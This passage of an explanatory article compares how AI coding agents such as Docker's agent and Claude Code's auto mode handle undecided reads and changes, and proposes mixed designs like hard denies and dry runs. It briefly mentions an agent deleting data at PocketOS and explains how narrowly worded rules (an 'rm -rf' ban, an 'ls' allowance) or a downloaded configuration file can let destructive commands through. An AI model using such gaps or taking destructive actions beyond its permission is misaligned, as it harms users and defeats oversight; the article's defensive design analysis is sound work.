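| Product and setting | Undecided read | Undecided change |
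|---|---|---|
| Docker, no mode chosen | Runs | Asks the user |
| Docker, "restricted" | Runs | Refused |
| Docker, "autonomous" | Runs | Runs |
| Claude Code, October 2025 | Runs | Asks the user, with a few exceptions for safe commands |
| Claude Code, auto mode | Runs | Runs if it edits a file in the project; otherwise a classifier decides |

Auto mode became the default on 14 August for new sessions on Claude Code's individual and team plans, while enterprise customers at first had to opt in. Wang and colleagues surveyed 21 products as of April and found none that relied on a model to judge whether an action matched the user's intention. They took this as evidence that people must stay in the loop. Auto mode weakens that evidence, though it still brings in a person after repeatedly blocking actions.

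The survey also covers products nearer the extremes. Aider, another coding agent, has no sandbox, while Codex runs in a container cut off from the network. Wang and colleagues call Aider easy to use but prone to incidents, and Codex safe but obstructive. They found no product that could both widen and narrow its limits in a principled way. The limits widen when users click "always allow", and nothing narrows them again.

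In Docker's product, a user looking at a confirmation prompt can switch the session from a cautious setting to "autonomous" with one keystroke, just when a tired person is most tempted to do so. The author of an agent's configuration file can also make "autonomous" the default. If the user has set no mode, a new session using such a file from the internet will run every call without prompting unless a specific rule or check stops it. Docker warns users to read these files first or to set their own mode, which always takes precedence.

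The wording of individual rules can also weaken either default. Docker's example of a prohibition blocks commands that begin with "rm" and contain "-rf", a common way to delete a folder. In autonomous mode, this rule wouldn't block a different command that deletes the same files. Permissions can also be too broad. Going by Docker's matching rules, permission for any command that begins with "ls", which lists files, would also cover a line that lists files and then deletes them. Docker says that these checks run on the user's own machine and aren't a security boundary, and it recommends a sandbox for agents the user doesn't trust.

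### Mixed designs

A common compromise is to leave reading open and close everything that changes something. This could have blocked the deletion at PocketOS, but the agent could still have read the stray token, and a stolen token can do harm elsewhere. In guidance covered by Help Net Security, Rittenhouse and Johnson warn against giving one agent access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. Open reading is reasonable for an agent that lacks at least one of these. The volume agent can read the inventory freely, but it doesn't need to read the contents of the volumes.

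Another compromise is to leave reversible changes open. Povey expected organisations to use strict rules in general and optimistic ones for a subset of operations. Claude Code's auto mode lets edits inside a project go ahead partly because developers can review them with version control. But the project folder is only a rough guide to what is recoverable, because version control can't restore a file that nobody added to it. For an undecided volume deletion, the enforcement point should check whether a retention rule covers that volume, and treat the deletion as irreversible if it can't find one.

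Some actions, which Anthropic calls hard denies, can stay closed whatever a user says. For example, the classifier is designed never to approve sending code or secrets outside, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. Organisations can add their own hard denies, and emptying the recycle bin would be an obvious one for the volume agent.

A system can also send an undecided triple to a dry run. For the engineer's request about yesterday's account, it could work like this:

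1. The enforcement point finds no stage for the triple and sets it to dry run.
2. The agent reads the inventory and proposes twelve deletions, none of which reaches the provider.
3. The engineer gets the list and a message saying that nothing has changed. If she has the authority, she can delete the volumes herself.
4. The account's owner gets the same list and a request to choose a stage for the triple.

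The engineer loses less than she would from a plain refusal, because the agent has already done most of the work. If this reduces the cost of not acting from $20 to $5, the threshold for an open default drops from 16.7% to 4.8% when a mistake costs $100, and from 2% to 0.5% when it costs $1,000. Cheaper refusals therefore strengthen the case for a closed default. The owner also judges a concrete proposal, which is easier than deciding in the abstract what the agent should be allowed to do.

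A dry run still reads real data, so the enforcement point should check the engineer's own access before the agent reads anything. If she has no right to see the new account, even a list of its volumes could be a leak. If the owner hasn't answered the request in step 4 by choosing a stage within, say, a week, the system should go back to plain refusals and tell both the owner and the engineer why, because the engineer may otherwise assume a decision is coming.
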